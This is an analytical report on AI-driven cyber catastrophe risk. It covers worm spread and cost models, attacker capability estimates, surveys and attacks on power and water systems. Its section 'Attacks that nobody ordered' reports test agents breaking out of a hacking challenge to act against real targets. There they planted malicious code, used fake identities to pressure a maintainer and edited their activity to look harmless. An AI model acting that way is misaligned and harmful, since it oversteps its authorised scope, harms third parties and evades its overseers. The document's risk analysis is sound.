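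An adaptive worm is likely to spread more slowly than WannaCry because it has to work out an attack for each target, but it can infect more kinds of machine. Assuming logistic growth with an initial doubling time of 38 hours, a worm starting from a single machine would need about 45 days to infect half of a pool of 400 million machines. At WannaCry's pace, it would need about 34 hours. If adaptability raised the pool to 2 billion machines, the slower worm would need less than four extra days to infect half of them. Adaptability therefore greatly increases the number of machines a worm could eventually reach, but the slower spread gives defenders weeks to notice it.

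Whether they could use that time depends partly on whether cleaned machines stay clean. Patching protects a machine less well against an adaptive worm than it did against WannaCry, and Guan and colleagues point out that surviving copies can retake machines that people have cleaned. If cleaning gives no immunity at all, the equation becomes:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − μI

The worm then dies out if μ is greater than β. Otherwise, the infected share of machines settles at 1 − μ/β. At roughly the Toronto worm's pace, defenders who cleaned each machine within two days on average would eliminate it. If they took a week, about two-thirds of the machines would stay infected indefinitely.

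This is the persistent outbreak that Steinhardt fears, as do Dubber and Lazar. Even a slow worm could cause one if it kept finding new ways in. On a network better defended than the Toronto one, β would be lower, and defenders could take longer than two days and still stop the worm.

### What the worms of 2017 cost

The damage from a worm is harder to measure than its spread. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that explains its method. In that study, Crosignani and colleagues added up the losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine that the worm hit directly, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared the companies' customers with similar firms without that connection, and estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion in revenue. The total of $9.1 billion is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

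That figure could be too high, because some of the lost sales went to rivals or were only delayed. But it also leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections occurred. Adding those would bring it to about $17 billion.

As a check, Halstead and Righetti started from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya had cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. With about 500,000 infections in Ukraine, that is $1,100 per infection. They raised this figure for richer countries in proportion to income and got a global total of only $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". Halstead and Righetti gave more weight to the company study and settled on about $10 billion, which they equated to roughly $17,000 per infected computer.

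WannaCry probably cost less per infected computer than NotPetya, since victims could sometimes recover their files and the worm left more of the system intact. If each infection had cost as much as one by NotPetya, WannaCry's total cost would have been about $4 billion, so this is probably an upper limit. Scaling up a study that put the cost to English hospitals at £6 million gives a lower estimate of about $1 billion.

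They have little confidence in that second figure, and the British data show why. The government estimated that WannaCry cost the health service £92 million, 15 times the hospital study's figure. If the rest of the world economy had suffered in proportion to the government's estimate, the global cost would have been $68 billion, or almost $300,000 per infected computer. That is hard to believe, so either the government's estimate is too high or the health service was hit much harder than most victims.

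### From $3.9 trillion to $100 billion

To estimate how much worse 2017 could have been, Halstead and Righetti first made three deliberately naive calculations:

- **WannaCry without a kill switch or a patch.** They let infections keep doubling and assumed that damage would grow in proportion. Eight more hours would have brought the damage to $210 billion, and 13 more hours to $3.9 trillion.
- **NotPetya released everywhere.** If the whole world had lost 0.5% of its output, as Ukraine's finance minister said his country did, the cost would have been $408 billion.
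- **Replacing ruined computers.** They applied Ukraine's reported loss of 5% of its computers to the world's 2 billion, at $500 for each replacement.

The last calculation contains an error. Five per cent of 2 billion is 100 million computers, which would cost $50 billion to replace, not the $25 billion given in the study. This has little effect on the conclusion, since neither figure includes lost business.

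The $3.9 trillion figure assumes exponential growth throughout, which gives 444 million infections, more than the 400 million machines the worm could attack. On the logistic curve, about 200 million machines would be infected after 13 hours. At the same cost per machine, the damage would be about $1.7 trillion.

Halstead and Righetti reduce the estimate much further, for two reasons. They find damage above $200 billion less plausible because defenders would have had time to patch machines or take them offline as the spread slowed. They also doubt totals above $100 billion because costs don't rise in proportion to infections. A company may have to shut down once 10% of its computers are infected, so infecting the other 90% adds much less.

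The second reason seems stronger than the first. An attacker could program the worm to spread quietly and release its payload only after infecting many machines, so defenders might have nothing to respond to until it was too late. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this, though they note that it would make the worm harder to write. But delaying the payload wouldn't increase the damage from losing one more computer in a factory that had already shut down.

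They also rely on scenarios from the insurance industry. *Bashe attack* (2019), produced by the Singapore research project CyRiM with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies and the insurance market Lloyd's, describes hypothetical ransomware that arrives by email. Once an employee opens the message, the malware spreads through the company's network and forwards itself to everyone in the victims' address books. In the mildest version, it encrypts 30 million devices within 24 hours, according to *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds* (Lloyd's).

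| | Mildest | Middle | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Computers encrypted | 30 million | about 60 million | about 73 million |
| Direct losses | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect losses | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

Halstead and Righetti inferred the computer counts for the two larger versions. In all three versions, cleanup accounts for less than a tenth of the total, and most of the direct loss comes from interrupted work and trade. The cost per computer is about $2,600 to $2,800, far below NotPetya's $17,000, which is partly why they distrust their own naive totals.

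The scenarios may understate the damage in some respects. CyRiM's advisers thought a worm could infect little more than 40% of a company's internal network, and most industries in the model have rates of 10% to 20%. But Halstead and Righetti list victims hit much harder in 2017, including a Ukrainian bank and the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, which each had 90% of their computers infected. The most severe scenario includes malware that deletes backups, yet the average loss per infected company is about $315,000 with or without it. Either the model assumes that losing backups hardly slows recovery, or something else offsets the effect.

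CyRiM describes the exercise as a stress test, not a prediction, but Halstead and Righetti base the upper figure of their estimate on it. They estimate that a worm released today would cost between $10 billion and $150 billion. They think a simple repeat of 2017 would do less damage now. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 computer that WannaCry had infected, and modern security software can detect a machine that suddenly starts scanning its network. A worm would have to be more sophisticated to get past these defences.

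The range is reasonable for a worm built on one very strong exploit, but it is a much weaker guide to adaptive worms.

### The CrowdStrike outage

An accident in July 2024 gives some idea of what happens when millions of computers fail together. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and prevented them from restarting. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

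CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to fix many of the crashed computers by hand. Even so, CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were back online six days after the accident. Parametrix, a company that models such outages for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

Divided among all 8.5 million devices, that is about $640 each. The real cost was higher, because the estimate leaves out smaller companies and the rest of the world. But it would have to be about four times the estimate to match the Bashe scenarios' $2,600 per computer, and more than 25 times to match NotPetya's figure. The outage therefore supports the view that damage stays limited when people can restore their computers quickly. It was an unusually favourable case, though, because the data on the machines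 was intact, the cause was public within hours, and nobody was trying to break the computers again.

However, the update crashed millions of machines in little more than an hour without spreading from one to another, because CrowdStrike already had access to all of them. NotPetya's makers exploited the same kind of access when they delivered the worm through M.E.Doc. At the Toronto worm's pace, growing from one infection to 8.5 million would take about 23 doublings, or five weeks. A worm that started from a widely used software supplier could skip that stage, so even a slow adaptive worm could do a lot of damage quickly.

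When recovery is slow, a single victim can lose billions. Uddagiri (2026) reports in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0* that the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover took five weeks to resume production after a 2025 attack. The estimated loss was £1.9 billion ($2.58 billion), more than the lower estimate for WannaCry's total losses. Artemis reported that CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, expects the ability to recover to matter more in future and thinks it may influence the cost of interrupted business more than traditional preventive measures do.

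### What insurers and central banks expect

Claude Mythos and its successors have made financial institutions more worried, but the institutions have mostly said that the risk is growing without estimating its size. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, concluded that recent advances in AI had increased the risk to financial stability from cyberattacks. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) mentions a possible loss of 2.2 percentage points of British GDP, but from a crash in AI shares, not a cyberattack.

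In November, the European Central Bank said attacks might grow because it expects attackers' money to limit their speed and scale more than expertise does, according to Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026). It also warned about shared suppliers, a concern the CrowdStrike outage illustrates. About a fifth of major incidents at banks between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 originated with outside providers.

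CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* estimates a 10% chance that claims will exceed insurers' plans by 20% of premiums, and a chance in the low single digits that they will exceed them by 30%. Global premiums should reach $16.4 billion in 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026), so 30% would be about $5 billion in extra claims. Even the mildest Bashe scenario would produce $10 billion in claims. CyberCube calls Mythos a good reason to review its assumptions, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw* suggests that actuaries reconsider how often they expect catastrophes.

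Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, reported in October that cyber insurance was still getting cheaper despite the warnings. Uddagiri attributes the softer prices to strong profits and competition. The falling prices are some evidence that insurers don't expect a huge rise in claims soon, but they are a poor measure of concern about a $10 trillion attack, because insurers would pay only a small part of the losses. In the Bashe scenarios they cover between 9% and 14%. The reinsurer Swiss Re argues that private insurers cannot carry the most extreme losses at all, as Hinton (2026) reported in *Swiss Re*.

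### What it would take to reach $10 trillion

Halstead and Righetti's upper figure of $150 billion would have to grow 67-fold to reach $10 trillion. The cost per computer gives an idea of what that would involve:

| Cost per computer | Source of the figure | Computers needed for $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | NotPetya | about 590 million |
| $8,700 | Naive version of WannaCry | about 1.1 billion |
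| $2,600 | Most severe Bashe scenario | about 3.8 billion |

The world had about 2 billion computers in 2019. At the Bashe scenario's cost per infection, infecting all of them would do only about half the necessary damage. At NotPetya's cost per infection, the attacker would need to infect nearly a third of them, assuming the cost per infection stayed the same as the worm spread.

A worm using a single exploit like EternalBlue probably wouldn't cause $10 trillion in damage. Even if it infected all 400 million vulnerable machines, the damage would have to average $25,000 per machine, about one and a half times NotPetya's average. An adaptive worm, or one carrying exploits for several operating systems, could reach more machines. It would then need to infect most of them before defenders reacted, either by spreading very quickly or by staying hidden for weeks. Slammer showed that a simple worm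 can spread that quickly. Moore and colleagues noted that if Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, people might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, but staying hidden on a billion machines for several weeks would be much harder.

To cost $10 trillion, a worm would also have to do lasting damage. The world produces roughly that much in a month, so the worm would have to stop all economic activity for about a month, or a third of it for three months. As a share of GDP, that loss would be more than 15 times what NotPetya reportedly cost Ukraine, where it hit about one computer in ten. It would equal almost 3,900 attacks as costly as the one on Jaguar Land Rover.

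An attacker could prolong the disruption by destroying backups, damaging hardware or reinfecting machines as fast as people repaired them. Each of these tactics has some precedent or experimental support, but no past worm has kept a large part of the world economy shut for months. Losses would reach $10 trillion more easily if the worm disabled equipment that everyone depends on, especially the power grid, because a long blackout would also stop businesses whose computers were never infected.

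## Who would release such a worm, and how likely is it?

A worm does harm only if someone able to build one releases it, deliberately or by mistake. For each kind of attacker, Halstead and Righetti estimate the chance that it could launch a *data-damaging* worm, which wipes, encrypts or corrupts files, and the chance that it would want to. They multiply these two chances by the likely damage to get the expected damage per year.

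### Five levels of attacker

The study borrows a scale from RAND's work on model theft, which ranks attackers by the largest operation they could carry out.

| Level | Examples | Largest operation | Number in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists | One person, several days, $1,000 | about 1 million |
| 2 | Professional hackers working alone | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
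| 3 | Criminal gangs, well-funded terrorist groups | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | 100 to 1,000 |
| 4 | North Korea, Iran | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 10 to 50 |
| 5 | United States, China, Russia | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | about 5 |

The numbers in the last column are rough, since they come from a small survey. Halstead and Righetti then give their own median estimates for a single year, assuming that AI improves no further:

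| Level | Could make an elite exploit | Could do the rest, given the exploit | At least one would be willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | 1% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| 3 | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| 4 | 33% | about 100% | 4% |
| 5 | 95% | about 100% | 3% |

Ability rises with the level of the attacker and willingness falls, so hardly anyone who wants to release a destructive worm can currently build one. Let cᵢ be the chance that attackers at level i can do both parts of the work, and wᵢ the chance that at least one of them is willing. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then

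P = 1 − (1 − c₁w₁)(1 − c₂w₂)(1 − c₃w₃)(1 − c₄w₄)(1 − c₅w₅)

With the figures in the table, P is about 4%, and states account for nearly all of it. The historical rate is higher, at about 13% a year, based on two such worms between 2009 and 2025. Two events are a very small sample, but a gap is also expected because the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya used a leaked exploit, and the calculation includes only attackers who make their own exploits.

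### Why individuals released worms

The high figures for individuals are based mostly on the years around 2000, when worms were easy to write. Of the 17 major worms in the study, 13 appeared between 1999 and 2004. Halstead and Righetti attribute four to nine destructive attacks from that period to individuals, or roughly one a year. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million computers in 2000 and, by one estimate, took one person two weeks to write. Its author apparently wanted to prove his skill. The authorities suspected the same motive behind Sasser, which took about two months to write and infected at least 500,000 machines in 2004.

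Creating a major worm then became harder. Microsoft introduced better email filters and regular patches, largely in response to these worms. After it changed the update settings in Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. In one sample of malware, the average development effort grew from about one person-month to ten between 2000 and 2018. Halstead and Righetti conclude that individuals stopped releasing major worms because they no longer could, and that some would start again if AI made it possible.

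That is plausible, although only four of the 17 worms damaged data, and someone who enjoys clogging the world's email may not want to erase people's files. Money may also now deter skilled hackers from releasing worms, because putting an elite exploit in a worm means giving up the millions of dollars it could sell for. This deterrent would weaken if AI made such exploits common. There are also about a million hobbyists in the world, and it would take only one who doesn't care about the money to release a worm.

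### What holds back gangs and governments

A worm reaches more victims than a targeted attack, but this has drawbacks for a criminal gang. Negotiating with thousands of small victims is tedious, and the worm might infect computers in the country that shelters the gang. It also attracts the attention of foreign governments. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic incident.

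North Korea's experience also suggests that worms make less money than targeted attacks. Victims of its WannaCry worm paid only about $250,000 in ransom, partly because of errors in the code. North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in targeted attacks.

Governments have further reasons for restraint. They can use a good exploit for spying instead, which other governments mostly tolerate, and a worm may also damage their own country, as NotPetya damaged Russian companies. For destruction, bombs often work better. Halstead and Righetti know of no state that has released a destructive worm since NotPetya. They think a state would be most likely to release one during a war. They estimate the yearly risk of this at 0.1% to 2%, based on forecasts of a 0.4% to 4% yearly chance of war between two leading cyber powers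 and an assumed 20% to 50% chance that one of them would then use a worm.

The people they surveyed were much less sure that gangs and governments would hold back. These are the median estimates of the chance that at least one attacker at each level would be willing:

| Level | Halstead and Righetti | Cybersecurity experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (gangs, terrorists) | 4% | 60% | 90% |
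| 4 (North Korea, Iran) | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| 5 (leading states) | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Putting each group's medians for ability and willingness into the formula above gives about 38% a year for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters (people who have scored highly in forecasting tournaments), compared with 4% from the study's own estimates. Combining medians like this is crude, but it shows how much the result depends on guesses about motive. The three sets of estimates differ much less on who could build a worm.

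History supports the lower figures, since no gang is known to have released a worm expecting it to damage a whole country. But the third level also includes terrorist groups, which the threat of prison might not deter. None has launched a major worm, but Halstead and Righetti are unsure whether any had the skill to do so when worms were easier to write. The record is therefore weak evidence of what such a group would do with a capable AI model. Halstead and Righetti have low confidence in all their willingness estimates above the second level.

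Some attackers also do far more damage than they mean to. The creator of the Melissa worm claimed in 1999 that its damage was accidental, and much of NotPetya's damage outside Ukraine was probably accidental too. An estimate of how many people want a global outbreak leaves out those who want a small one and lose control of it. Survey respondents thought less skilled attackers were especially likely to make this mistake, and AI would increase those attackers' abilities the most.

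### A survey of the risk

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Twenty-one people took part in the first round, in July and August 2025, and 17 in the second, in December 2025 and January 2026. Thirteen in each round were superforecasters. The other eight in the first round and four in the second were experts in cybersecurity or in AI's effects on it. The willingness figures come from the second round, so the experts' medians for them are based on only four people's answers.

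In the first round, respondents estimated the damage from worms in 2026 twice, once assuming that AI would improve no further and once assuming that it had already reached the threshold described earlier, where 25% of moderately skilled hackers (level 2) can make elite exploits. Respondents were to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

| Median estimate for 2026 | AI improves no further | 25% of moderately skilled hackers can make elite exploits |
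|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more: experts | about 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The condition for the right-hand column was hypothetical, so the column is not a forecast for 2026. Respondents expected safeguards to reduce the risk, though they disagreed about how much.

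Both groups thought that this level of AI would make a $10 billion worm at least three times as likely. Some increase is easy to believe. Suppose a quarter of the world's 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers (2,500 to 25,000 people) could make elite exploits, and one professional in 10,000 would be willing to release a destructive worm. Between one and ten professionals would then be willing, and the chance that at least one of them could make the exploit would be between 25% and 94%.

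The size of this range points to a weakness in the study's model, which assumes that all attackers at one level have the same ability and does not count how many are willing to attack. Halstead and Righetti say they would probably include the number of attackers if they rebuilt the model.

They also reject some of the survey's results. Past worms suggest an average of about $1 billion in damage a year, so they call the respondents' baseline totals of $10 billion and $15 billion "implausible". Small worms can't explain the difference, because most of the damage should come from the few largest. The totals are also hard to reconcile with the respondents' own estimated chances of a $10 billion worm, which imply expected damage of only about $1 billion a year for the superforecasters and $2.4 billion for the experts.

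A few answers about extreme outcomes may explain part of the discrepancy. Even with no further progress in AI, the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage in 2026, and the median expert gave 0.095%. A 0.1% chance of that much damage adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage, which could be as much as the superforecasters' whole total. An answer of 0.01% would have added a tenth as much, and 27 years of data can't show which answer is better.

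This one-in-a-thousand figure is the survey's most relevant number for a global catastrophe, but also one of its least reliable. It covers damage of up to $10 trillion, so greater damage should be less likely. Halstead and Righetti's own model stops at $150 billion. But the study leaves out adaptive worms, which might not need an elite exploit, so the survey may understate how many people could soon launch a damaging worm.

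The survey has other problems. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had already commented on drafts of the study. Respondents first read a 16-page summary of the argument that left out the study's own estimates, and they could not discuss their answers. Nobody can check most of the answers against events, because the questions assumed a condition that was not met. The survey also ended before Mythos appeared.

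*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a much larger and broader survey, collected the views of 272 AI experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause catastrophic harm over the following five years. They put that chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 if companies and governments took no new measures. For weapons and cyberattacks, it stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards in place.

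The two surveys measured different things, so this result can't be compared directly with one in a thousand, though it sounds far more alarming. In the Delphi study, harm is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. $100 billion is a hundredth of $10 trillion, and spread over five years it equals the $20 billion a year mentioned earlier. The category also includes biological and autonomous weapons, so the result is not specific to hacking, let alone worms.

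The study warns that its percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. Respondents gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards, so either the threshold is easy to reach or people were reluctant to give very low numbers. The survey is good evidence that AI experts take weapons and cyberattacks seriously, but it can't give the probability of a catastrophic worm.

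### Attacks that nobody ordered

Halstead and Righetti's estimates of ability and willingness cover only people. An AI agent might also attack because doing so helps it finish a task, even if its user never asked for an attack.

This happened in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, researchers set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. They deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

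In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

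The agents were trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, faulty instructions had led them to believe that it could not be solved within the rules, which may have encouraged them to break out of the exercise. The faulty instructions don't fully explain this, since an agent sometimes broke out even with correct ones. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it thought this unnecessary for models trained to behave safely.

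It is hard to tell whether Mythos 5 knew its targets were real. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed and cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. That looks like an attempt to avoid being caught, but an agent might do the same if it believed it was in a simulation.

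The evidence for a misunderstanding is stronger for the break-ins during Anthropic's own tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a site where programmers download code, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models lacked the usual filters against misuse, but Anthropic says they had been through their normal safety training.

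A false belief does not excuse everything they did. Anthropic later assessed the incidents and found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests for biased reasoning and recklessness. It could not identify a single cause in the model's training, but found that biased reasoning had decreased over time across its released models.

These incidents make an accidental AI attack more plausible, because they show that an agent can start one without aiming to cause damage. The attempt on the software project is particularly relevant to worms, since NotPetya also began with malicious code inside a legitimate program. But AISI did not report any code that copied itself or destroyed data, and no agent tried to break into AISI's own systems. AISI could also end the runs at any time, which it could not have done if an agent had been running its own copy of an open-weight model on captured computers.

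We can infer little from the rate of ten runs in 122 about how often this would happen elsewhere, because the task was hard and the usual filters were off. Researchers could test this more directly by giving agents a difficult task on an isolated network, where spreading to other machines would help but nobody had suggested it, and counting how often the agents copied themselves. A low count would be only partly reassuring, because it is hard to build tests that predict how a model will behave in the real world, as Anthropic acknowledged after its own incidents.

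## Could attacks on power, water and food supply kill millions?

A cyberattack could kill large numbers of people by cutting off what they need to stay alive. Electricity matters most, because water pumps, hospitals, petrol stations and cold stores all depend on it, and few of them have backup power for more than a few days. The death toll would depend on how many people lost power and for how long, which would depend in turn on whether the attacker could reach the machines that generate and distribute electricity.

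### From an office computer to a turbine

A power company's office computers handle email, bills and payroll. Its operational technology runs the physical plant, mostly through *programmable logic controllers*, small rugged computers that read sensors and control valves, pumps and switches. A hacker who controls every office computer can disrupt billing but still needs access to the operational technology to stop a turbine.

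Well-run companies keep the two networks apart. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Insider Threats Reshape Cybersecurity Risks in Power Grids* describes a study of transmission systems which found that outside attackers may have to get past several barriers to reach sensitive equipment, but insiders, or outsiders with their help, can bypass some of them.

An attacker who gets through then needs to understand the site. Plants use controllers of different makes and ages, and a number in a controller's memory could represent a pump speed at one plant and a tank temperature at another. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that the expertise and effort required have often discouraged hackers from trying.

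Many plants also have separate safety controllers that shut down equipment when pressure or temperature leaves a safe range. In 2017, hackers used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, says the operation took two years. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the attack.

Finally, staff can often run equipment by hand, though this has become harder because companies have cut staff as they added remote control. Hammer notes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that two people can now run a plant that once needed six. Two people can open a few valves for an afternoon, but they would struggle to run the whole plant by hand for a month.

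### What attackers have achieved so far

| Attack | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Power to about 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Power to about a fifth of Kyiv | Up to 75 minutes |
| Poland, December 2025 | A turbine at one heat and power plant | A short time, with no loss of heating |
| Britain, July 2026 | One small generator | 4 days, with no reported power cuts |
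| Minnesota, July 2026 | The water plant in the city of Braham | Nearly 2 hours |

In 2015 hackers took over the control screens of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and switched off substations. Engineers drove to the substations and switched them back on by hand.

The Polish attack hit many more sites but cut off hardly anyone. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats almost half a million customers. They damaged controllers at the farms, many of which had default passwords. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national team for handling such attacks, the grid operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept generating. Losing the output of all 30 would not have destabilised the grid. At the heating plant, security software blocked the malware, although the hackers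 had probably been in the network for months.

The investigators later discovered that hackers had also attacked a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says that the hackers stopped a steam turbine and its water treatment system, and that operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on.

Analysts disagree about who did it. CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, according to The Hacker News (2026). In *ELECTRUM*, the security company Dragos attributes the attack with moderate confidence to the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. If Dragos is right, some of the world's most experienced grid hackers caused a smaller power cut in 2025 than they had ten years earlier.

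The attacks of 2026 were numerous but brief. Attacks on 26 and 27 July affected more than 30 Minnesota water systems, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). In Braham, staff restored service within about two hours, and WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports no physical damage. Similar attacks reached 12 states and caused some flooding, low water pressure and boil-water advisories. Hackers also shut down a British generator that month, which a British government source called "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity, according to Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*.

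Attacks on refrigeration have done more lasting damage. In May 2026, hackers broke the freezer compressors at an Israeli food plant, which stopped work for over a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad. In October, an attack defrosted the refrigerators of 150 to 200 Intermarché supermarkets in France and almost 100 shops of another chain, according to KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026). Spoiled stock in a few hundred shops is far from a famine, but engineers could not restore the broken compressors from a backup, and the same was true of the centrifuges that Stuxnet wrecked.

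In November 2026, the Times of India reported that a cyberattack had blacked out several Israeli cities, but Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) found no confirmation of the cause.

Some hackers may be choosing to do less damage than they could. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside the networks of US infrastructure companies for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. The hackers spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Court records describe another years-long campaign, against US power companies and the Department of Energy (Jones, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, August 2026).

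The short outages in the table are therefore not an upper limit on what a state could do. But the Chinese hackers have not publicly tested whether they can turn their access into a working attack, and no cyberattack has yet blacked out the US grid.

### What AI has added

The clearest case of an AI-assisted attempt to hack industrial equipment occurred in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. An unknown hacker broke into the office network of the city's water and drainage utility and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a server connecting the offices to the industrial systems, identified it as important without being told, and tried a long list of passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports no sign that the hacker got any further.

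The hacker had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it. Claude supplied the knowledge and found the server within hours, but then failed at a single password prompt. The case is therefore good evidence that AI helps attackers find industrial systems, but weak evidence that it helps attackers control them. Dragos says current models offer attackers no new methods specific to such equipment.

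Seven months later, hackers were using AI to write attack scripts for a widely used family of industrial controllers made by Siemens. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning from five US agencies, judges that the hackers were probably exploring targets and preparing for later disruption. The hackers looked for poorly protected controllers connected to the internet. The agencies think AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts.

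Sabin (2026) adds in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the targeted device played a key role in the attacks on American water systems. A hacker might once have had to buy such a device or study its manuals first. Experts told Sabin that AI speeds up this preparation but has not fundamentally changed how hackers get in.

So far AI seems most useful for attacking many small, badly protected sites. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most are small and have no IT department. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) quotes the security firm Tenable, which says small utilities typically lack specialists in protecting industrial equipment. Attacking thousands of these systems at once could be much worse than attacking them at different times, because they would all need the same engineers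 and replacement parts. But each system serves only a small area, so to cut off tens of millions of people, an attacker would have to make the power grid collapse.

### How a grid collapses and restarts

Grids store very little electricity, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down, and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second (hertz). Before any controls respond, the frequency falls at a rate of about

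f₀ × d / 2H

where f₀ is the normal frequency, d is the shortfall as a fraction of the running generators' capacity, and H is the grid's *inertia*, the number of seconds for which the spinning machinery could supply full power from its own motion. Take a 60-hertz grid with an inertia of 4 seconds. A 1% shortfall lowers the frequency by 0.075 hertz per second, and a 30% shortfall lowers it by 2.25.

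The generators' controls start to raise output within seconds. If that isn't enough, automatic switches disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest, which engineers call *load shedding*. In Texas this has traditionally started at 59.3 hertz. The grid in the example would reach that level in about nine seconds after a 1% shortfall and in a third of a second after a 30% one. If the frequency keeps falling, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortfall worse.

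A grid can also fail line by line, in what engineers call a *cascading failure*. Operators can't choose the route electricity takes, so when one line shuts down, its load moves to others. If those overload, they shut down too, and the failure spreads. To prevent this, operators run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line, generator or transformer, but it may not survive several failures at once.

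Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers begin with a few that don't, usually hydroelectric or diesel plants, and use them to start larger ones. They reconnect customers in small blocks, since too large a block would lower the frequency enough to shut everything off again. They then join the restored areas. Spain and Portugal did this within about 16 hours after losing almost all their power on 28 April 2025, and Spain had help from the French and Moroccan grids. A country whose neighbours had also lost power would have to restart its grid without such help.

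### Hijacked air conditioners and water heaters

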